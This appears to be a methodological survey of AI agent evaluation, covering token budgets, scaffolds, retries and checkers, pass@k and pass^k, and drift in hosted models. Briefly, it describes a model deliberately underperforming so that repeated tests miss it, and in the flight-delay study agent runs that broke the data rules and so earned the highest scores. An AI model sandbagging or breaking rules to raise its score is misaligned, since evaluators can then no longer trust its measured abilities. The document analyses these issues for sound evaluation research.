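Agents' rankings may be more stable than their scores. According to Starace, a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking largely intact. Rankings are less reliable when testers put more work into some models than others, because extra tuning can make a model look stronger than it would with equal effort. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds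 for two of the models it tested and less on the rest.

### Token budgets

If an agent needs 3 million tokens to reach a correct answer and the limit is 2 million, the trial fails. The success probability at a token limit B is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer within B tokens. This probability cannot fall as B grows, as long as the agent never uses the extra tokens to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

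The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the effect of inference compute in most detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Claude and GPT models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per trial on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary when the conversation grew too long. Each model attempted each task ten times. The scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct in half the trials, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half.

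The table gives the average gain in points from the budget that published tests typically use to the largest budget in the study. Where the typical budget is a range, the starting point is its upper end.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
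| SWE-Bench Pro | Software maintenance | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Only the first two benchmarks are operational, and their gains are small partly because their starting points were generous. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related work, reports that performance rose by about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens, and by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million. If these figures are averages over the same models, they must be relative increases,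 since a gain of 22 points would exceed the total gain of 11.9 in the table. A relative increase of 25% would raise a score from 40% to 50%, for example.

On FrontierMath, the paper reports an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points. The gain varied widely between models, and because the test used 12 problems, the average is fewer than one and a half problems per model. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the scaffold included feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when it did not, so part of the average gain comes from feedback that few users could provide.

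On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the automated grader may miss improvements, or the scaffold may not suit the task well. The models also had no tools on this benchmark. AISI argues that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. By that reasoning, a larger budget may do little for a booking agent that cannot check whether it applied the policy correctly. Neither publication tested customer service, however.

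The scoring method favours large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues scored each trial by its best answer, even if the agent later replaced it with a worse one, so a model's score could never fall as the budget grew. When they counted only the first or last answer in a secondary analysis, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. Agents could also submit many answers per trial, which itself affects the score, so the gains do not come only from working longer.

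In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the smallest model's average score on finished trials fell as the time limit rose. Part of the reason is that weak attempts that would have run out of time under a shorter limit now finished and counted toward the average. The decline disappeared when the comparison included only configurations with at least three finished trials under every limit.

### Larger budgets and newer models

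McFadyen and colleagues also conclude that tests with a fixed budget increasingly understate what models can do. They measured how steeply each model's success rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks. Newer models tended to have steeper curves on three of six benchmarks: FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of 71 short cybersecurity tasks. The rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94 for the cybersecurity tasks, which ten models attempted, and 0.60 for the other two, which six attempted. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. On the remaining three benchmarks, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.20.

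McFadyen and colleagues measured separately how many tasks a model could solve and how reliably it solved them. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two trials, then measured how often the model solved the tasks within its reach. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on all except HealthBench. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six. Reaching more tasks and solving them more reliably can substantially raise both pass@k and pass^k, whereas each change in the three-task example mainly raised one of them.

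For cybersecurity tasks, AISI has also described how success grows with the budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

Here b is the gain in success rate each time the token budget doubles. In the study's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens yields the same gain as going from 2 to 4 million, but takes 25 million extra tokens instead of 2 million. The relationship is approximate, and it cannot continue indefinitely because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. AISI also cautions that its samples are too small for precise estimates of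 success rates.

This smooth average can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In a longer exercise on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI attributes the smooth curve to the range of task lengths. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so each increase in the budget lets agents complete more of the longer tasks. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and distorts estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. The strongest models succeeded 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when given 50 million. The estimated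 trend in this task length over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, so it can affect every step of a trial. For instance, a little training on examples of correct tool calls may help a model that understands a booking request but formats its commands wrongly. Extensive training can add new skills. The result is then better described as a new model than as better elicitation of the old one, though there is no sharp boundary between the two.

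The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows how large the effect can be and how much it depends on other settings. In the minimal scaffold, at the developers' suggested temperatures, DeepSWE-preview repaired 31.4% of issues, compared with 16.4% for the original Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0, its lead shrank to four percentage points. In the other scaffold, which its developers had used to train it, DeepSWE-preview scored three points below the original at temperature 0, so a tester who tried only that combination would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

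Fine-tuning can also raise a model's average score while making it worse at some tasks. The retrained model that Milletarì and Kundu studied scored higher on average on travel bookings but did worse on 24 of the 104 tasks. Even if noise explains some of those losses, a company whose customers mostly make the affected kinds of request might be better off with the original model.

### Why repetition cannot correct weak elicitation

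Suppose the agent that has to find its own method, with a success probability of 0.08, gets a thousand trials. Its pass rate will be close to 8%, with a standard error of less than one point. The informed agent's 80% is nowhere near that range. If p is the success probability under the tester's settings and p* the probability under better ones, the average squared error of the pass rate as an estimate of p* is

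(p* − p)² + p(1−p)/n

where n is the number of trials. More trials shrink only the second term. Here the first term is 0.52, while the second falls from 0.07 with one trial to less than 0.0001 with a thousand. The typical error is still about 72 percentage points.

The same thing happens with real agents. Devstral-2 does better in the minimal scaffold than in the one with more features, but another hundred runs in the scaffold with more features would not show how much better.

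Measures of consistency can mislead readers further, because an agent that lacks something essential fails nearly every time. On the outcome-consistency scale of Rabanser and colleagues, an agent with a success probability of 0.08 scores 0.71, while one with a success probability of 0.8 scores only 0.36. The badly equipped agent looks more dependable, and a reader might take its steady failures as proof that the model cannot do the task. A model that deliberately underperforms could fail just as steadily, and repeating the test would not be enough to reveal that it was doing so.

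The records of failed trials sometimes show which setting to change. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that 34.5% of the trials without feedback ended because the agent had used all 10 million tokens, which suggests that a larger budget might help. The share was 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on HealthBench. Nearly all the other trials ended when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens would probably help little in those trials, but the agent might still be missing a fact or a tool. Testers can check this only by supplying the fact or tool and measuring again.

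### Best effort or ordinary use

Evaluators disagree about how hard they should work to raise a score before publishing it. The argument for trying hard is strongest when the test is meant to detect a dangerous ability, because a model that fails under default settings may still succeed for a determined user with a better scaffold and a larger budget. The larger budget need not be expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's trials cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Token prices also tend to fall, so a budget that only a well-funded group would use today may later be routine.

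A company that buys a finished booking agent needs a score measured with the vendor's settings, at a price the company would pay, and without feedback to the agent on whether its last answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues accept that such feedback is realistic mainly where an outside check already exists, such as tests for code. A score that depends on this feedback overstates how well the agent would perform for the company.

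Testers making a best effort can always try another prompt, so the score also partly reflects their skill and patience. McFadyen and colleagues describe even their large budgets as a conservative lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve. Trying many settings can also push the reported score too high. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of two points, the highest of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. Testers need fresh trials of the winning prompt, preferably on other tasks, to remove this bias.

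Ordinary use is hard to define too, because one customer may stop an agent after a minute and another may let it run overnight. AISI describes a measure from Irregular, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, that could help a user choose a token budget. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who pays for results, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities would need a larger one.

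For budgets, testers can serve both purposes by publishing the success rate at every level, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. An airline can then look up the rate at the budget it would pay for, and a government institute can look up the rate at the largest budget. At present, readers often cannot tell under which conditions a score was measured. Of 61 published sources surveyed for the benchmarks in the study, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

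Prompts and scaffolds have no single scale like this, which makes it harder to compare models fairly. McFadyen and colleagues advise using the same procedure and matched budgets for every model. Holding the scaffold fixed prevents testers from favouring one model with extra tuning, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others, as planner-then-executor suited Gemini but not Haiku. A buyer who can choose the scaffold would learn more from each model's result with the scaffold that suits it best, provided the testers put similar effort into every model.

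## When repeated attempts are part of the elicitation

Suppose a tester runs the booking agent ten times on one request and it passes seven times. Those trials estimate how often the agent succeeds in a single attempt, and ten more would make the estimate more precise. Now suppose the airline's system lets the agent try each request three times and keeps a successful result if there is one. The extra attempts are now part of the product, like a larger token budget or a better prompt, and a tester who measures that system is estimating how often it succeeds within three attempts. If the agent's single-attempt success rate is 0.7, the system's success rate may be as high as 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973.

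The tester has to repeat trials of the three-attempt system as well, with each trial running from the first attempt to the result the system returns. In the AI Security Institute's study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues ran ten trials of each task to measure each model, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers within a trial. Running 20 trials instead of ten would not have changed the expected score, but allowing only one answer per trial would have lowered it on all five benchmarks.

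Readers of published scores often cannot tell repeated submissions within a trial from repeated trials. Of the 61 sources the study surveyed, 46% did not say how many answers an agent could submit in a trial, and 56% did not say how many trials the testers ran per task.

### Forms of retry

In parallel sampling, several copies of the agent each attempt the task from a fresh start, and a person or program picks one result. In repeated submission, a single agent submits an answer, learns whether it is right, and continues if it is wrong. The feedback can also reveal what went wrong, so that the agent can correct that mistake. For example, a failed unit test may point to the faulty function, or a booking system's error message may show that the fare does not allow a change.

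Even feedback limited to "correct" or "incorrect" can reveal the answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, an agent that has been told that four options are incorrect can find the answer by elimination alone. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

The usual pass@k formula applies to parallel attempts, which are independent if the conditions stay fixed, but not to successive attempts by an agent that remembers its earlier ones. Such an agent may do better on its second try because it has ruled out one approach, or it may keep repeating the same mistake.

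### Why retries need a checker

A working system can match pass@k only if it recognises a successful attempt whenever there is one. If an agent has a 0.5 probability of success on every task and makes three independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A system with a perfect checker therefore delivers a correct result 87.5% of the time, while one that picks an attempt at random does so 50% of the time, which is no better than a single attempt and takes three times as many attempts.

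Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Suppose one accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, and the system delivers the first result that the checker accepts. On each attempt, the checker accepts a correct result with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, accepts a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and rejects the result with probability 0.45. The chance of delivering a correct result within three attempts is

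0.45 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45²) ≈ 0.74

The system delivers a wrong result about 17% of the time and nothing at all in the remaining 9%.

More attempts would not close the gap. Pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, but this system can deliver a correct result at most 82% of the time (0.45/0.55), because each extra attempt adds another chance to accept a wrong result. The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If p is 0.1, the same checker accepts wrong results twice as often as correct ones (0.18 against 0.09 per attempt), so at most a third of tasks end with a correct result, however many attempts the agent makes.

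### What a correctness signal adds

McFadyen and colleagues compared how often an agent's first answer was right with how often at least one of its answers was right. The table gives the gain from allowing more than one answer, in percentage points, averaged across six models. The last column shows how many answers the agents needed to reach 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without signal | Gain with signal | Answers needed (without / with) |
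|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

The signal made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents got about 24% of the questions right on the first answer, and eventually about 33% without the signal and 50% with it. Successful trials with the signal used slightly more answers on average, which suggests that the signal helped by getting agents to keep looking rather than by leading them to the right answer faster.

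SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where the signal clearly raised eventual success. The larger gain with the signal on TerminalBench is probably misleading. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 66% of TerminalBench trials contained a correct answer with or without the signal. The gain looks larger with the signal because the first answers in those trials were worse. That was probably chance, since the agents had not yet received any feedback.

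The gains without the signal also depend on a checker, because the study scored each trial by its best answer. The checker hardly matters on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct repair kept it, so a user who takes the last answer gets the full benefit. On HealthBench, agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who takes the last answer loses some of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a language model picked among the answers and recovered much of this loss on some benchmarks.

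### One long trial or ten short ones

A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens can use them all in one trial or split them among ten. According to AISI, a long attempt leaves the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by checking in their saved trials whether the agent had reached a correct answer within the full budget and within a tenth of it. The figures in the table are averages over the six models.

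| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long trial | At least one of ten short trials | Budget above which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
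| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget across several short trials helped a lot on the two question-answering benchmarks but only a little on the three where the agent works in an environment with tools. There, a short trial can run out of tokens before the agent finishes, so ten short trials did worse than one long trial until the total budget was very large.

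The comparison allows the same total number of tokens on each side, but the number used probably differed. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, nearly all the trials without the signal ended before the tokens ran out because the agent kept repeating an answer. One long trial could therefore leave much of its budget unused, while ten short trials gave the agent ten real attempts. Some of the large gains on these benchmarks may come from using more tokens in total.

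Grading errors may also have contributed on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues checked the automated grader against two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so false passes could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. On HealthBench, its scores typically differed from the stronger models' consensus by about 0.24, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. The scores were too high as often as they were too low, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the errors cancel out. They do cancel out in an average, but ten attempts count as a success if any one of them scores above the threshold, so one score that is too high can turn a failure into a success. The errors were concentrated on particular tasks, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

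On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short trials, although each trend is based on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short trials than with one long one. These models solve more tasks in a single long trial, which leaves fewer for fresh attempts to solve.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the best result an agent has reached at each point in its token budget, and concludes that larger budgets favour splitting the work among more separate sessions run in parallel. A system can also combine the two approaches. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents did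 better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared. A verifier could score every attempt on these tasks, which made it easy to pick the best result.

### Failures that cannot be undone

A tester can give the booking agent ten attempts at a request because the software restores the database before each one. An airline has no such reset, so a second attempt starts with the changes made by the first. If the agent refunds a fare to the wrong card and then refunds the right one on its second attempt, the airline has paid twice, and a grader that requires one exact end state would fail the result. The customer has also read what the agent told her the first time.

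For tasks like this, pass@k describes something the airline cannot do, and the figures that matter to it are pass@1 and pass^k.

The system also has to detect a failure before it can try again. Most of the failed Thinkingbox-Bench trials that Li and colleagues examined looked normal on the surface, so they would not have triggered a retry.

Developers can make some actions reversible by having the agent work on a copy of the database and applying only the set of changes that a checker accepts. Software teams already work this way when they keep an agent's repair in a separate copy of the code until it passes the tests. The approach fails for anything that reaches another person, such as a phone call or an email, though the agent can still repeat steps that only read information. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats the difference between reversible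 and irreversible actions as basic to any comparison of retry methods, and requires test domains that differ in the feedback they provide and in whether actions can be undone.

### Choosing a result and ranking agents

Repeated attempts can help a lot in getting a good result but provide little evidence about which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured both on a single machine-learning task. An agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and edited the code to improve the predictions. The program learned from 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent could run up to 40 experiments and check its changes on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the final program on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. The score was the AUC,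 the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

The experiments comprised 584 runs in three studies. The first ran six scaffolds with six hosted models, three times per pairing, in 116 runs. The second ran three of those scaffolds with two models, 52 times per pairing, and the third ran the same three scaffolds with a larger model, 52 times each.

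In the second study, every run that obeyed the task's rules improved on the original program. The six pairings had average scores between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

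They estimated the number of runs that a reliable comparison would need as

runs per pairing ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting the widest gaps between scaffolds on the same model, with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, would take from about 39 to about 113 runs of each pairing of model and scaffold, depending on the gap. Because these gaps were chosen for being the widest in the data, the true differences may be smaller and need even more runs.

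Three attempts were still enough to get a better program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a team that makes several attempts, rejects any that break the rules, and keeps the one with the best score on the labelled flights. With three attempts, the median score on the unseen flights rose by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and with ten it rose by 0.0136. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

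Retries help because runs of the same pairing vary in score, which also makes agents hard to rank. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best of three runs will typically be about 0.8 standard deviations above the median, or 0.009 here, which is close to the measured gain. The team can get this gain because scores on the labelled flights rank a pairing's runs in almost exactly the same order as scores on the unseen ones, so it can use them to reliably pick a strong run.

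Several attempts with a smaller model can score about as well as one attempt with a larger model. In the third study, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, but the best of three Flash attempts had a median of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for a single GLM-5.3 attempt. At the study's list prices, excluding reasoning tokens and discounts for repeated input, three Flash attempts cost about $1.90 and one GLM-5.3 attempt about $9.50. The larger model's advantage ranged from 0.0055 to 0.0152, depending on the scaffold.

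### High scores from broken rules

The simulated team rejected rule-breaking attempts before it looked at the scores, which is an important step. Ten of the 312 runs in the second study broke the task's data rules. In five, the program also trained on the labelled 2006 flights, which the agent was supposed to use only for checking. In the other five, it used information from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, although the rules required it to fit all its statistics on the training data.

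The seven highest scores in the study all came from these ten runs. The highest was 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that obeyed the rules. A team that chose by score alone would therefore pick a rule-breaking run whenever one of the seven was among its attempts. If it drew its attempts at random from the 312 runs, the chance of this would rise from about 2% with one attempt to 7% with three and 20% with ten.

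None of these runs had access to the unseen flights. Learning from more recent data may have made some programs better at predicting delays, but the task did not permit it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and reading every suspicious case. They searched for two kinds of violation, so they could have missed others. They recommend that teams make violations impossible where they can, for instance by keeping the labels behind an interface that returns only a score.

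A checker's accuracy can also depend on what it is used for. The labelled flights were an almost perfect guide to scores on other flights from the same year, but a weak guide to scores on the next year's flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained, and the benefit of choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Within a pairing, the 2006 and 2007 scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

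All of this comes from one task, and the number of runs needed to rank agents will be different on others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also worked out the selection policy after scoring the runs.

### When retries hide the effect of training

Retries can also make two models look alike. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on the 507 Thinkingbox-Bench tasks, with 20 trials per task for each model. Pass@1 rose from about 52% to 61%. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two models were almost indistinguishable. Estimated pass^k was higher for the retrained model, so it repeated its successes more consistently. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

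On that reading, the training worked much like elicitation, because it brought out an ability the original model already showed some of the time. A tester who wants to know whether the original model can ever do these tasks could have learned nearly as much from 20 attempts and a perfect checker as from retraining it. A company whose agent gets one attempt per customer would still gain nine points from the retrained model.

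But pass@20 can hide large differences between the two models. If training raises the success probability on a task from 0.3 to 0.6, pass@20 is above 99.9% both before and after. The measure can change noticeably only on tasks where at least one of the models rarely succeeds, so the two results would be close even if training had greatly improved success rates on the other tasks.

The tasks a model solves can also change while the total stays similar. The original model failed all 20 trials on 54 tasks, and the retrained model also failed all 20 on 35 of them. The retrained model therefore solved the other 19 at least once. Since the totals at pass@20 nearly match, it must also have failed every trial on a similar number of tasks that the original had solved at least once. Chance could account for many of these changes, because a model with a 0.05 probability of solving a task in each trial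 fails all 20 trials more than a third of the time.

The result also does not set a limit on what training could do. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k describes repeated attempts with the current model and does not predict or bound its performance after training.

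## Trials that are not independent: sessions, drift and memory

The formulas for pass@k, pass^k and the standard error assume that trials of a task are independent and that the agent's probability of success stays the same from trial to trial. Some papers state part of this assumption. For example, *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), which tests agents on computer-security exercises, specifies that its three runs of each task share no memory. But Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, point out that many studies take for granted that a model's average performance does not depend on when they query it.

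Trials may not be independent if they run in the same session, meaning a batch run close together in time, because they share server load, rate limits and live data. Conditions can also change between sessions, when a provider changes a hosted model or a website changes its pages. A trial may also leave behind something that affects the next one, such as a note in the agent's memory, a cached file or an altered database.

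### Good days and bad days

If a tester runs all ten trials of the booking request in one busy hour and the server is slow, the time limit may cut off several trials that would have passed at night. This matters more for agents that often come near the limit. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) tested software-repair agents built on two sizes of the open model Gemma 4. The time limit stopped 12.6% of the larger model's trials on one set of tasks and 0.3% of the smaller model's on another, so a slow server would probably have hurt the larger model much more.

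Shared conditions also distort pass@k and pass^k. If the booking agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on good days and 0.4 on bad days, and half of all days are good, its average success rate is 0.6. If three trials fall on three unrelated days, the chance that all succeed is 0.6³, or 0.22. If they fall on the same day, it is the average of 0.8³ and 0.4³, or 0.29. Running all three on the same day also lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.94 to 0.89, because retries on a bad day run under the same bad conditions.

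A tester who runs every trial on a single good day would instead estimate pass^3 at about 0.51.

### How session differences enter the error

Suppose testers run M tasks N times each in every one of S sessions, and that conditions in a session shift the whole score up or down. Write V for the variance of these shifts and W, as before, for the average within-task variance. For a claim about the same M tasks,

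variance of the score = V/S + W/(S × N × M)

Running more trials per session shrinks only the second term. The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark with 50 tasks, W = 0.12, and session shifts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Sessions | Trials per task in each session | Total trials | Error from sessions (points) | Error from trials (points) | Combined error (points) |
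|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 500 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With one session, the error never falls below 2 points, however many trials the testers run. Spreading 500 trials over five sessions gives a better estimate than running 5,000 in one.

The problem is worse when testers compare two elicitation settings and run each in its own session. Each score then has its own 2-point error, and the difference between the scores has an error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, before adding trial noise. An apparent 3-point gain from a new prompt could easily come from the difference between sessions.

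In Nguyen's tests with the larger Gemma model, one version of the agent repaired 20 of 30 issues, and a variant repaired 16 in another session under a different server load. Nguyen concludes that the data cannot show whether the gap came from the change to the agent or from the session.

### An unchanged agent on a local machine

Nguyen also measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between sessions. The smaller Gemma agent attempted 128 repair tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It passed 103 of 512 trials in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.17 percentage points. Nguyen calculated from the variation between repeated trials of the same task that trial noise alone would give such a difference a standard deviation of 1.44 points. The two sessions therefore differed no more than independent trials would be expected to. On another 48 tasks with two trials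 each, three sessions gave 19, 21 and 20 passes out of 96.

The agreement held for individual tasks too. The number of passes per task correlated at 0.92 between the two larger sessions. The correlation was high partly because of the choice of tasks. The agent failed all eight attempts at 83 of the 128 tasks and passed all eight at ten, so only the remaining 35 could show run-to-run noise.

Two sessions are still weak evidence that results do not vary between sessions. If session shifts had a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of 1.17 points or less would occur about 29% of the time. The set-up was also unusually stable, because the model's weights stayed fixed on a local machine and each trial ran without network access in a fresh container (an isolated software environment). The result shows how steady an agent can be under those conditions, but it does not measure drift in a hosted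 model.

Nguyen built the agents for a public competition, whose scores give a rough upper limit on how much a scoring service's results vary between sessions. In Nguyen's recount of 29 submissions of six unchanged sets of agent files, the standard deviation was 1.56 tasks out of 58, or 2.7 points. That figure includes trial noise, so differences between sessions probably contributed less. The competition used the larger Gemma model for these files.

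### When a hosted model changes

A tester sends requests to a hosted model through an endpoint that the provider controls. According to Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, an endpoint can respond normally while the model behind it changes. The provider may replace the weights, store them at lower precision, install new server software or route requests to other hardware. The usual monitoring of speed and availability does not detect these changes.

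*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by requesting a single token from each of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities the models gave. It identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, run by seven of the ten providers. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

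Many of these changes in token probabilities may have no visible effect on an agent's score, but some changes alter behaviour substantially. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok on X ran with modified system prompts after bad updates or unauthorised changes by employees.

Averaging over sessions does not solve this problem. The term V/S applies only if sessions vary around a stable average, as they would with a server that is sometimes busy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes temporary fluctuations from silent updates, which can change a model's behaviour permanently. If an update raises the booking agent's success rate from 60% to 66% halfway through a study, the average of 63% is wrong for both versions of the model. Website changes cause the same problem for web-browsing agents. A redesigned page can break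 a tool that worked the week before, and new information can make the answer key wrong.

### Testing a hosted agent again

Few published studies seem to have re-tested the same hosted agent on different days, and the available ones are small. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), agents built on GPT-4.1 searched particle-physics data for signs of a new particle. The team ran the same set-up on five days, including a weekend, with 16 runs in each batch. Replies came faster at the weekend, but average results stayed fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the team considered normal fluctuation.

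With 16 runs a day and a failure rate of about 20%, the failure rates on two days would typically differ by 14 points by chance alone, so the experiment could detect only a very large change in reliability. The averages also cover only the runs that finished successfully. Five days of runs cannot show what happens over months, though the paper calls the result promising for long-term stability.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, repeated some of their tests of personal-assistant agents. In one condition, the agent received the user's relevant preference and had to act on it in 284 tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 93.0% in the original run and 89.2%, 87.8% and 88.6% in three reruns. The original score is about 4.5 points above the average of the reruns. If the trials were independent, that gap would have a standard deviation of about 2 points at most. A change in the hosted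 model could explain the gap. But the reruns covered two models in four conditions, and chance would produce a gap this large in at least one of the eight comparisons about a quarter of the time.

The longest series comes from Tschisgale and Wulff, but it involves a single question and no agent. They asked one dated version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. The 6,930 answers earned 63.2% of the available credit on average, with no upward or downward trend. They report that daily and weekly cycles account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and produce swings of 14 points. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, but did not test this explanation.

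Their own figures suggest a much smaller effect. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of 26/√10, or 8.2 points. A rough calculation from the published strengths of the cycles puts the observed value at about 8.3 points. Differences between sessions, including the time of day and the day of the week, therefore contributed a standard deviation of only about 1 point, and probably no more than 3. The search also tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level. Six were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

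Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week, with several repetitions each time. Even if the cycles are not real, this protects against a single unusual day. Princeton's *Key Findings* recommends retesting agents at regular intervals to catch silent declines. *GardenBench* (2026) aims to make daily testing of language models affordable. It sends the same prompts at the same time each day, and the whole set costs less than $50.

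### Agents that remember earlier trials

A booking agent that keeps notes between requests may do better on later trials because it has already found the right fare rule. It may also repeat an early mistake that it recorded as the correct method. Or it may copy a stored answer, which does not show that it could work out the answer again.

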